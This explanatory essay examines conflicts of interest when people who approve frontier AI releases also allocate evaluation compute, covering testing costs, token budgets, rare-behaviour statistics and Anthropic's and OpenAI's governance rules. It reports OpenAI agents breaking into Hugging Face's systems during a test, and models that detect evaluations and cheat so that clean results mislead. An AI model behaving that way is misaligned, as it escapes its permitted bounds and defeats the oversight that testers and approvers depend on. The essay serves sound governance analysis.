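# Conflicts of interest when staff who approve AI releases also allocate scarce evaluation compute

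## What is the conflict of interest, and who can have it?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, test each new model before releasing it. Testers look for abilities that could do severe harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for weaknesses in the model's behaviour and safeguards. This work uses evaluation compute, which is processor time or the model usage it supports. The same processors could train the next model or serve paying customers, so a person or body, the allocator, has to decide how many the testers get. The approver makes the release decision, the formal decision to let the public or the company's own staff use the model. An approver who is also the allocator, directly or through subordinates, has a dual role. Someone in that role who wants the model released can limit the search for reasons against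 release without falsifying anything.

Suppose an executive at an AI developer has promised customers a new model on 1 March. By mid-February, the evaluation team has given the model ten attempts at a simulated break-in to a company network, and it has failed every time. The team asks for 2,000 processors for two more weeks, enough for a hundred attempts. The executive refuses because the company will need those processors on launch day. The team correctly reports that the model never got in during the ten attempts. On 28 February, the executive reads the report, notes that the tests found nothing, and approves the release.

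Nobody in this story lied, and the model may be harmless. But the clean report could be a false negative, meaning that the tests missed a dangerous ability the model has. A model that succeeds on average once in fifty independent attempts would fail ten in a row about 82% of the time, and a hundred in a row about 13% of the time. The person who relied on the report had also decided how thorough the testing would be.

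### From a trained model to a release

Developers use different job titles and some are more formal than others, but the work between the end of training and a release falls roughly into six steps.

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Evaluation team | Chooses the dangers to test for, the tasks and the number of attempts |
| Allocation | Allocator | Grants, cuts or refuses the compute, staff and time in the plan |
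| Testing | Evaluation team, sometimes with outsiders | Runs the tasks and tries to bring out the model's full ability |
| Report | Evaluation team | Sets down what it ran and what the model did |
| Recommendation | Safety lead or committee | Compares the report with the company's rules and advises for or against release |
| Decision | Approver | Releases, restricts, delays or cancels |

The rules in the fifth row are usually a frontier safety policy, in which a developer publishes its rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. The executive in the invented case acted at only two of the six steps, the allocation and the decision.

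Processors are the easiest of the rationed resources to count, but testers' time, engineers' time and access to the model are also rationed. Testers have to read through what the model did and work out whether a failure was real. Engineers build the simulated networks, repair the tasks that break, and do much of the elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. The final version of the model may exist only a few days before launch, and testers may need a variant without its safeguards, which somebody has to prepare and agree to hand over. An allocator could therefore grant every processor in the plan and still cut the testing short by delivering the model late.

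### What makes it a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where the concern was doctors and researchers with financial ties to drug companies. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993), Dennis Thompson described it as a set of conditions under which judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the soundness of a study, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", typically money. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) instead defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment or action on a primary one. Thompson's definition in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009) is slightly stricter, requiring circumstances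 "reasonably believed to create a substantial risk".

An approver's primary duty is to judge whether the model meets the company's standard for release. The secondary interests are anything else the approver stands to gain from approving it, such as revenue, more valuable equity, a better reputation or a met deadline. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the second chapter of the National Academies' report, counts professional advancement and personal recognition as secondary interests alongside money. According to the chapter, rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate fairly, not because it is more corrupting. By that reasoning, the promised launch date is a secondary interest even if the executive's pay does not depend on it. The chapter treats most secondary interests as legitimate, so wanting a launch is not wrong in itself. It objects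 only when secondary interests outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

In the chapter's account, the primary interest depends on the purpose of the activity, though an executive might argue that earning revenue is the primary duty and safety testing is a constraint on it. The law professor Marc Rodwin (2018) gives a more legal definition in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, which requires that a person have an obligation to serve a party or perform a role. Someone who signs a release under a frontier safety policy has arguably taken on such a role for that decision, whatever the rest of their job involves. At a developer with no such policy and no legal duty to test, it is harder to argue that an executive has a conflict of interest. The executive has competing interests, but Rodwin holds that these amount to a conflict of interest only when they compromise an obligation.

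On the National Academies' account, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways the person, so finding one is a judgment about the situation and not an accusation. The chapter gives several reasons for not looking only at a person's record or the merits of the decision, as people with conflicts often ask. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. The people affected by a decision often cannot judge its merits, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Influence can also work without the person noticing. All of these reasons apply to the invented case, where a customer could read the whole test report and learn nothing about the ninety attempts that never took place. If evidence emerged that the executive had refused the compute in order to keep the result clean, the main issue would be misconduct, which calls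 for a different procedure.

The vocabulary used here for conflicts of interest comes from medicine, which offers only modest evidence of their effects. The Institute of Medicine reported that reviews sponsored by a drug company were more likely than others to reach conclusions in the company's favour, even where the underlying findings were unfavourable. It also acknowledged that such patterns do not prove bias, that most of the studies were observational, and that some prominent physicians thought the concern far out of proportion to the evidence. This research dealt with doctors, researchers and drug companies, so applying it to AI developers relies on analogy.

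### Separation of duties

Financial control has long limited concentrated power through separation of duties, the rule that no one person controls all the steps of a process in which error or abuse would do serious harm. The U.S. Congress set up an early American example in *An Act to establish the Treasury Department* (1789), though the Act does not name the rule. The Treasurer could pay out money only after the Secretary of the Treasury granted a warrant, the Comptroller countersigned it and the Register recorded it. An Auditor examined the public accounts and passed them to the Comptroller for a decision. To steal through this system, an officer would have needed accomplices or inattentive colleagues.

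The Act that divided these powers also removed the most obvious reasons to abuse them. Section 8 barred these officers from carrying on trade, owning ships, buying public land or dealing in government securities. An offender faced removal, a permanent bar from federal office and a penalty of $3,000, when the Secretary's salary was $3,500 a year.

Accountants later worked such checks into professional standards. According to Hay's *Internal control* (1993), the American Institute of Accountants in 1936 defined "internal check and control" narrowly, as the methods a firm uses to safeguard its cash and other assets and check its bookkeeping. The 1949 definition added operational efficiency and adherence to management's policies. It is this wider definition that could cover processor time and a safety policy. For the US government, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025),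 published by Congress's audit office (GAO), emphasises controls that prevent trouble over those that detect it afterwards. It has a separate heading for segregation of duties, which is the same rule under another name.

The analogy with money is weaker in one respect. Financial controls mostly guard against improper payments, which leave a warrant, an entry in the accounts and a missing sum. When an allocator turns down a request for compute, the test isn't run, and an auditor will find no evidence of the refusal unless someone kept the request.

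### Why a dual role is not enough

Suppose a developer pays a scientist a fixed salary to run its release tests from a reserved pool of processors. She decides how much of the pool each model gets and whether it passes. She owns no equity, has no launch target and will not lose standing if a model fails. She has a dual role, but under the definitions of Thompson and the Institute of Medicine she has no conflict of interest, because she has no secondary interest that could influence her judgment. She would have one if she held stock options or had publicly announced a release date. A salesman with a launch bonus has a stake in the release but no duty to judge whether the model is safe, so he does not have this conflict either.

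The scientist may well have a conflict of obligation, the National Academies' term for two duties that could each reasonably take priority. If two models need testing in the same week and the compute pool can cover only one properly, she faces a hard choice but gains nothing by choosing badly.

Rodwin argues that the Institute's definition departs from established legal usage, in which divided loyalties or dual roles can create a conflict of interest without any personal gain. His example is a physician who enrols her own patient in a drug trial. As a clinician she owes the patient the best treatment, but as a researcher she owes the trial good data, and the trial may expose the patient to a worse therapy. By the same logic, an executive who must both keep the product teams supplied with processors and judge whether their model is safe has a conflict, even if the executive owns no stock in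 the company.

In practice, the two definitions will often give the same result for AI developers. The Institute of Medicine counts the wish to do favours for colleagues as a secondary interest, so under its definition an allocator who feels loyal to the product team already has a stake. Where the definitions differ, the narrower one has a practical advantage, because it identifies the stake and the second power as separate things that a company could remove. However, it may exclude a conscientious person whose two duties do conflict.

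### Three forms of the conflict

The conflict is simplest when one person has a stake in the launch, approves the release and allocates the evaluation compute, like the executive in the hypothetical case. That person needs nobody else's agreement, and an organisation chart is enough to reveal the problem.

A company can split the two powers between two people and still have the conflict if both report to a superior who wants the release. For example, the head of safety might approve releases and the head of infrastructure allocate evaluation compute, while both report to a chief executive who has promised investors a spring launch. The chief executive can influence both decisions without making either, by setting the priorities for allocating compute and judging both people's performance at the end of the year. In accounting, too, checks between subordinates have failed to cover the people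 above them. Hay cites a US commission on fraudulent financial reporting, which observed in 1987 that some frauds involved transactions under management's direct control, outside the system of internal accounting controls.

In the remaining form, the approver does not allocate compute but depends on the allocator for a budget, staff or promotion. A head of safety who blocks the head of research's model in March may have to ask the same person for testing compute in April. The National Academies chapter describes this kind of power in universities, where deans are several steps removed from the research but control appointments, promotions, salaries and space. In a passage that Rodwin quotes, the same Institute of Medicine report gives the hypothetical example of a dean who has a large holding in a medical device company and could assign laboratory space in ways that favour it. Laboratory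 space is probably medicine's closest equivalent to evaluation compute, since researchers can find out little without it. A safety officer such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for implementing that company's frontier safety policy, may be in this position, depending on who sets the officer's budget and pay.

The company behind all three can also have a conflict of interest. Rodwin describes an institutional conflict of interest, which arises when an organisation performs two roles that clash. His example is an institution that evaluates a medication while earning income from its sale. A developer that tests its own model before selling access to it fits this description closely. Dividing the powers among staff can reduce their individual conflicts, but the institutional conflict remains because they still work for the company selling access to the model.

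Thompson and the Institute of Medicine both judge the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Likelihood rises with the size of the stake, the length and closeness of the relationship and the person's discretion. A lab technician's conflict is generally milder than a principal investigator's, because the technician decides less. The executive in the invented case had wide discretion, since no rule set how many attempts were enough. Harm depends on what is at risk, how far the consequences spread and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. Thompson warns that people who answer for each decision may still escape scrutiny for the cumulative effect of their decisions and for the policies behind them. An annual testing budget is one such policy, and a panel could carefully review every release that year without asking who set it.

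## Why is evaluation compute scarce, and how does the amount change what tests find?

The executive in the invented case refused the testers 2,000 processors because the company would need them on launch day. Real developers face a similar choice. Most testing uses inference compute, the processor time a model needs to produce output. Paying customers also use it, and research uses it more and more. Some of that research is done by agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. A testing team that asks for more compute may in effect be asking its colleagues to run fewer agents.

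Safety monitoring uses the same pool of compute. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token, a short chunk of text that the model reads or writes, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads.

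Monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour while a model works, not to measure what the model can do. But OpenAI requires it for any evaluation in which a model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model uses tools. If the hypothetical team had to run this monitoring on its 2,000 processors, the 20% overhead would leave about 1,670 for the test. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead, so the company has to absorb it.

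After the break-in, OpenAI also paused many research workloads until engineers could move them to better isolated environments. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads for Astra, its unreleased flagship model, were still waiting. A testing team in that position could have enough processors but no approved environment in which to use them. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads ahead of other research.

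### Why agents cost more to test

The older kind of benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, is a list of questions that the model answers once each. An agent tested on fixing a software bug reads files, runs commands, tries a repair and starts again if it fails, and the tester pays for the compute used at every step.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs. Testing one agent on 50 software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163. The most expensive run on GAIA, a test of general assistance, cost $2,829 before any savings from caching. A single software task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending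 on the model and on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and controls when it can retry.

Those prices mostly covered one attempt per task. Careful testing multiplies them by the number of repeats, scaffolds and versions of the model. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over a software benchmark with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models, and that a development cycle can involve dozens of such passes. Versions of the same model can also differ in skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, received two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A developer that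 had tested only an earlier checkpoint could have released a model more capable than its report described.

AISI paid about $10 on average for a long attempt at a hacking task, and less than $60 for the most expensive. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550 per model, or $35,500 for ten checkpoints. Public prices are only a rough guide to what a developer gives up by using its own compute, and its private tests may be far larger. Still, a large developer seems unlikely to refuse a request of this size because of money alone. A shortage of free processors in the week before launch is a more plausible reason, as is a shortage of secure environments or of staff to read the results.

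More processors do not always make tests faster. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that on two agent benchmarks, interaction with the test environment, such as waiting for a simulated website to respond, took about 34% and 41% of the evaluation time. Running the model faster would not reduce that time.

Testers can save money by running fewer tasks, which works well for ranking agents but much less well for predicting their scores. Ndzomga selected tasks of middling difficulty, which between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and left the rankings largely intact. The best predictions of scores explained 90% of the variation in the easiest setting, but only 65% when the test included an unfamiliar scaffold.

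A frontier safety policy usually depends on whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, which its rank among other models does not establish. The shortcut also discards the hardest tasks, where a new and dangerous skill might first appear. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) similarly warns that a partial budget can save money while covering the wrong groups of tasks. A developer could reasonably use a reduced test to follow progress during training, but it would be a poor basis for approving a release.

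### The squeeze on outside testers

Outside testers work with less time and compute than a developer's own staff. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some of them had far less time with new models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared one access point with other testers and quickly hit its usage caps, so they could not run large evaluations before launch.

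Harder tests have also become more expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten flaws could cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of running models on it.

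Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that the windows are short, access is limited and benchmarks are expensive because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies choose to let testers in, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Axios relied on the testers' own accounts, some of them anonymous, and testers want more access. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had already warned in early 2025 that outside evaluators faced significant access constraints and that tighter security would make access harder.

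Some evaluators want testing to start much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any public release. OpenAI has moved towards this by requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Either change would add checkpoints to test and so increase the demand for compute.

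### How scores move with the budget

In several fields, a small compute budget lowers models' scores, which matters more than making them a little noisier. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, showed this in March 2026 by letting models work for much longer than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

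AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, an increase that could put it over a danger threshold. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to establish the true success rates, and AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* later expressed the effect in human working time. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on hacking tasks, this horizon was roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

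The token budget matters because longer tasks use more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI compared seven models on that network and a simulated industrial control system, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Using the extra tokens required no particular skill from the person running the model, so an attacker with enough money could buy them too.

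A low limit does not always mean that testing was careless or self-serving. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for one of its regular measurements because, without it, models succeed so often on the available tasks that AISI can no longer calculate a time horizon or compare models. AISI acknowledges that the limit artificially lowers success rates, so the result is misleading if someone reads it as the most the model can do.

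Extra compute does not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, larger budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without it. The gains below are averages over both conditions.

| Benchmark | Usual limit per attempt | Limit in the study | Average gain |
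|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

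The two largest gains varied widely from model to model, with spreads of 10 to 11 points. Gains in software were small partly because testers already use generous limits there. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is small, yet every model levelled off within it. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak. If that is right, hacking tests are among the tests where a tight budget lowers scores most.

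How testers spend the tokens also matters. Letting a model submit several answers raised its best result on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. Counting the best of many answers can overstate how useful a model is to someone who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. For hacking this seems fair, because an intruder can tell when a password works.

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. An allocator who copies the testing budget from the previous release may therefore miss more capability each time.

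### A fixed budget in mathematics

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test of five models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

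Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once, two and a half times as many as in the fixed test. The five solutions cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the fixed test.

The fixed test missed three of the problems because the successful attempts at them cost between $363 and $1,384, above the test's $300 limit. Repeating the original test might never have found those solutions, because each run would have stopped too soon. Spending more did not guarantee a solution. Astra solved two of the three in only one of three attempts, and a further 172 attempts at other problems produced no solutions.

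This benchmark measures mathematical capability, not safety, and Epoch AI had no release to approve. It may also miss some mathematical ability, because a model must both make a discovery and formalise it. The comparison is still useful because the answers are easy to check and the spending is public. The fixed test found solutions to only two of the five problems, and a security test that fell short by the same amount would report only two of five ways to break into a bank.

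Even the larger effort left solvable problems unsolved. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra might not have found the additional solutions even with more money, since others used different systems and methods.

### Finding rare behaviour with few samples

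Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will almost certainly miss them, but a widely used model will produce them regularly. If one reply in a million is harmful, a model that answers a million queries a day will give one harmful reply a day on average.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a fraudulent email, to five fairly small open models that had undergone safety training, without using any of the usual tricks for getting round safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the best of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama looked safer than another model with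 few samples per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

Drawing 10,000 samples of everything would take too much compute, so Angell and colleagues use a statistical method called importance sampling. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that harmful answers become common, and draw samples from this copy. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, so an answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the copy counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The average weight across all samples, with harmless answers counting as zero, estimates the original model's risk.

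With 500 samples, the method can estimate a harmful-answer probability of about one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester who drew 500 ordinary samples would see no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a tester at a shared, rate-limited access point is unlikely to have.

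In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to large-scale use. They estimate the probability p that each test query draws out the bad behaviour, then convert p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest-scoring queries and extend it to forecast how likely the worst query is to draw out the behaviour when many more queries are made than were tested.

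In misuse tests, forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. For the single worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time across the settings tested, compared with 72% for a simpler alternative. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts also assume that test queries resemble those real users will send, which a developer cannot know before release.

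Both methods make it harder to use cost as an excuse for not looking for rare behaviour. But they deal mainly with short replies, which are cheap to sample. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, 10,000 attempts at a single hacking task would cost $100,000. The same kind of extrapolation also might not work for a task with hundreds of dependent steps.

### What a series of clean runs is worth

Testers with a limited budget will often have only a series of clean results, and a short calculation gives an idea of how reassuring it should be. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has a certain hazard, and let q be the probability that a single run reveals the hazard if it is there. The runs are independent and never raise a false alarm. A hazardous model then passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the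 light of evidence, the probability that a model is hazardous after n clean runs is

p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p].

The table uses invented values, p = 0.2 and q = 0.05.

| Clean runs | Chance that a hazardous model passes them all | Remaining probability of a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 13% |
| 30 | 21% | 5.1% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| 110 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Ten clean runs reduce the risk only from 20% to 13%, and six in ten hazardous models would pass them. Sixty clean runs reduce it to 1.1%. Fifty more lower it by only about one percentage point, so an allocator may be sensible to refuse them, especially if the processors could be used to test for another danger. How low the risk should be before release depends on how bad the hazard is, which the formula doesn't include.

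The right number of runs depends heavily on q, the chance that a single run reveals a hazard that is present, and nobody knows q in advance. If q is 0.01, sixty clean runs leave a 12% risk, about what ten runs leave in the table. A tester needs about 3/q runs for a 95% chance of catching a hazard that is present, or about 60 runs when q is 0.05 and 300 when it is 0.01. The choice of n therefore determines how often a hazardous model will pass, which matters most when the approver makes that choice.

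### Why more runs may not help

Real test runs are not independent. They may share a prompt, a scaffold, a time limit or a broken tool, and if one of these hides the hazard in the first run, it will probably hide it in the rest. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A thousand runs with one wording may therefore reveal little about the next wording a user tries. Results also varied between problems in Epoch AI's repeated attempts, where Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed every attempt on most problems.

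Suppose the chance of a hazard is still 20%, but there is an even chance that the test is faulty and can never reveal it. If the hazard exists, each run of a sound test has a 10% chance of revealing it, so the average across sound and faulty tests is still 5%. Ten clean runs now leave a risk of 14%, close to the earlier figure, but sixty leave 11%, where the simple formula gave 1.1%. Even a million more would leave it at 11%, because clean runs can show that a sound test would have revealed the hazard by now, but not that the test is sound.

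A time or token limit can be this kind of fault. Twenty attempts of 2.5 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt of 50 million. On The Last Ones, where no model finished with less than 30 million, the twenty short attempts would probably all fail. A report of those twenty failures might still look more thorough than a report of one success. For tasks like this, an allocator has to make runs longer before adding more of them.

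More compute can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, either. In its call for better tests, Open Philanthropy asked for "construct validity", meaning that a high score should go with high real-world performance and a low score with poor performance. Its example was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that measures a precursor of the most dangerous skills but does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown software flaws. Running the exercises a hundred times would give a more precise score, but measuring the ability to find those flaws requires a different test, which takes skilled people as well as compute.

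The hardest fault to correct is a model that recognises the test. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat and detect when someone is evaluating them, so testers must guess how they would behave in real use. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, q is close to zero however often the testers run it. The clean results may even mislead them, since they look like consistent good behaviour. Compute could still help if the team used it for more realistic tests or to examine the model's internal activity. In the invented case, the executive would have learned very little from a hundred more attempts on the same simulated network if the model had detected the simulation.

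## Who approves releases and who allocates compute at the leading developers?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each name the people who approve a release and the people who must find resources for safety work, and at each company the two groups overlap. Anthropic does this in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and OpenAI in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. Neither company's governance rules mention processors, so identifying who sets the testers' share of them requires some inference.

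| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses or recommends | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who approves | Chief executive and RSO together | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Who provides resources for the policy | RSO oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" | Chief executive or designate |
| Who allocates evaluation compute | No mention in the governance rules | No mention in the governance rules |
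| The board's part | Learns of approvals afterwards; must approve in one special case | May review and reverse decisions |
| Date of the rules | July 2026 | April 2025 |

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have policies of their own, and their arrangements may differ from these.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The RSO has six listed duties. The two that matter most here are approving relevant development or deployment decisions based on risk assessments, and overseeing the policy's implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, handles reports that staff have broken it, and interprets unclear wording.

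The RSO shares the most important approval with the chief executive. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of the company's models and whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, comment on the draft. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and settle any deployment or development plans that depend on it.

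The procedure has no rule for settling a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. The RSO can block a release that the chief executive wants if both have to agree, but is only a senior adviser if the chief executive's view prevails. The wording fits a veto better, since it gives the decision to both, but an employee would need courage to test that by opposing the chief executive.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model. For a public release between reports, it promises to publish a separate analysis if it judges the model significantly more capable than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. That judgment depends on testing, so a model tested with too little compute might look no more capable than its predecessor, and the rule would then not require a new analysis.

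### What "sufficient resources" could mean

The clause about resources could mean that the RSO holds both powers, deciding what resources the testers get and then approving the model based on their results. It could instead mean that the RSO has a duty to stop anyone else from giving the testers too few resources.

The wording supports reading the clause as a duty. The RSO oversees the allocation, which is a weaker role than making it, and the clause covers only the resources needed to implement the policy, not all of the company's compute. "Sufficient" sets a minimum, so an RSO who deliberately left the testers short of resources would be failing at the job as Anthropic describes it.

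But somebody still has to decide how much effort is sufficient. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but gives no figure. Ten clean runs and sixty clean runs could both count as significant effort, although sixty are far more reassuring. Because the RSO interprets the policy, the RSO would presumably choose between them, even on the more protective reading, and would then help decide whether the resulting assessment was adequate.

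In the invented case, an RSO who controlled the processors could grant or refuse the team's request for more. An RSO with only a duty to secure enough resources would have to take the request to whoever runs the company's computing. If that person refused, the RSO could approve the model based on ten attempts or withhold approval until the processors arrived. The power to withhold approval gives the RSO leverage to get compute, which is a reason to make one officer responsible for both approving releases and securing compute. The leverage works only if the officer is willing to delay a launch that colleagues, and possibly the chief executive, are counting on.

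### Whether the RSO has a stake

Holding both roles would not by itself give the RSO a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition, which also requires a secondary interest. Anthropic's governance rules describe the RSO as "a designated member of staff". They do not name the holder, rule out other jobs, or set conditions on pay, equity or reporting line. A full-time RSO on a fixed salary would resemble the scientist with the reserved pool of processors. An RSO who also ran model research would compete with the testers for compute, and one with a large shareholding would gain from a successful launch.

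The RSO may be a senior figure. Under the rules, staff must be able to report a breach of the policy to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO, a precaution that makes most sense if some executives might work under the RSO.

Anthropic is much stricter about the interests of outsiders. An organisation that reviews a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their reporting chain. Close personal relationships with Anthropic staff, such as family ties, are also disqualifying. It would be unreasonable to apply this standard unchanged to the RSO, because few employees could meet it while the company pays their salaries. Still, by including the reporting chain, Anthropic accepts that a superior's stake can compromise a subordinate's judgment, and the same reasoning applies to reporting lines inside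 the company.

Anthropic also acknowledges that safety work competes with other work. Its policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company hopes that publishing these goals will force it to do work that would otherwise be hard to prioritise and resource, because it needs collaboration and sometimes sacrifices from several parts of the company. Anthropic says in the policy that such work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

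That remark is about measures to reduce risk, and testing is only part of the evidence for them. It is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic has denied testers compute, but it does mean the company recognises the pressure on an allocator, which makes the conflict less speculative. The roadmap may also help. According to the policy's web page, by April 2026 Anthropic had met its goal of launching several ambitious security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals for running them (Anthropic, 2026). A public target for evaluation compute could in principle work the same way, although a target for launching projects is easier to meet than one for testing thoroughly.

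### Who writes Anthropic's rules

The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The people who apply the standard therefore also draft it. Anthropic issued a complete rewrite of the policy on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4, the fourth revision of that rewrite, followed less than five months later.

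These rules can limit testers' time even if they never mention compute. Anthropic originally required a round of evaluations every three months. After one round finished three days late, the company changed the interval to six months in October 2024, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. The looser rule gave testers more time for each round, which can improve the tests, but it also left longer gaps between rounds.

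The board and the trust receive each Risk Report, along with the internal comments and the decision, after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. Their own approval is required only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already posed by other developers' models. Relying on a small set of tests that found no problems does not by itself require their approval.

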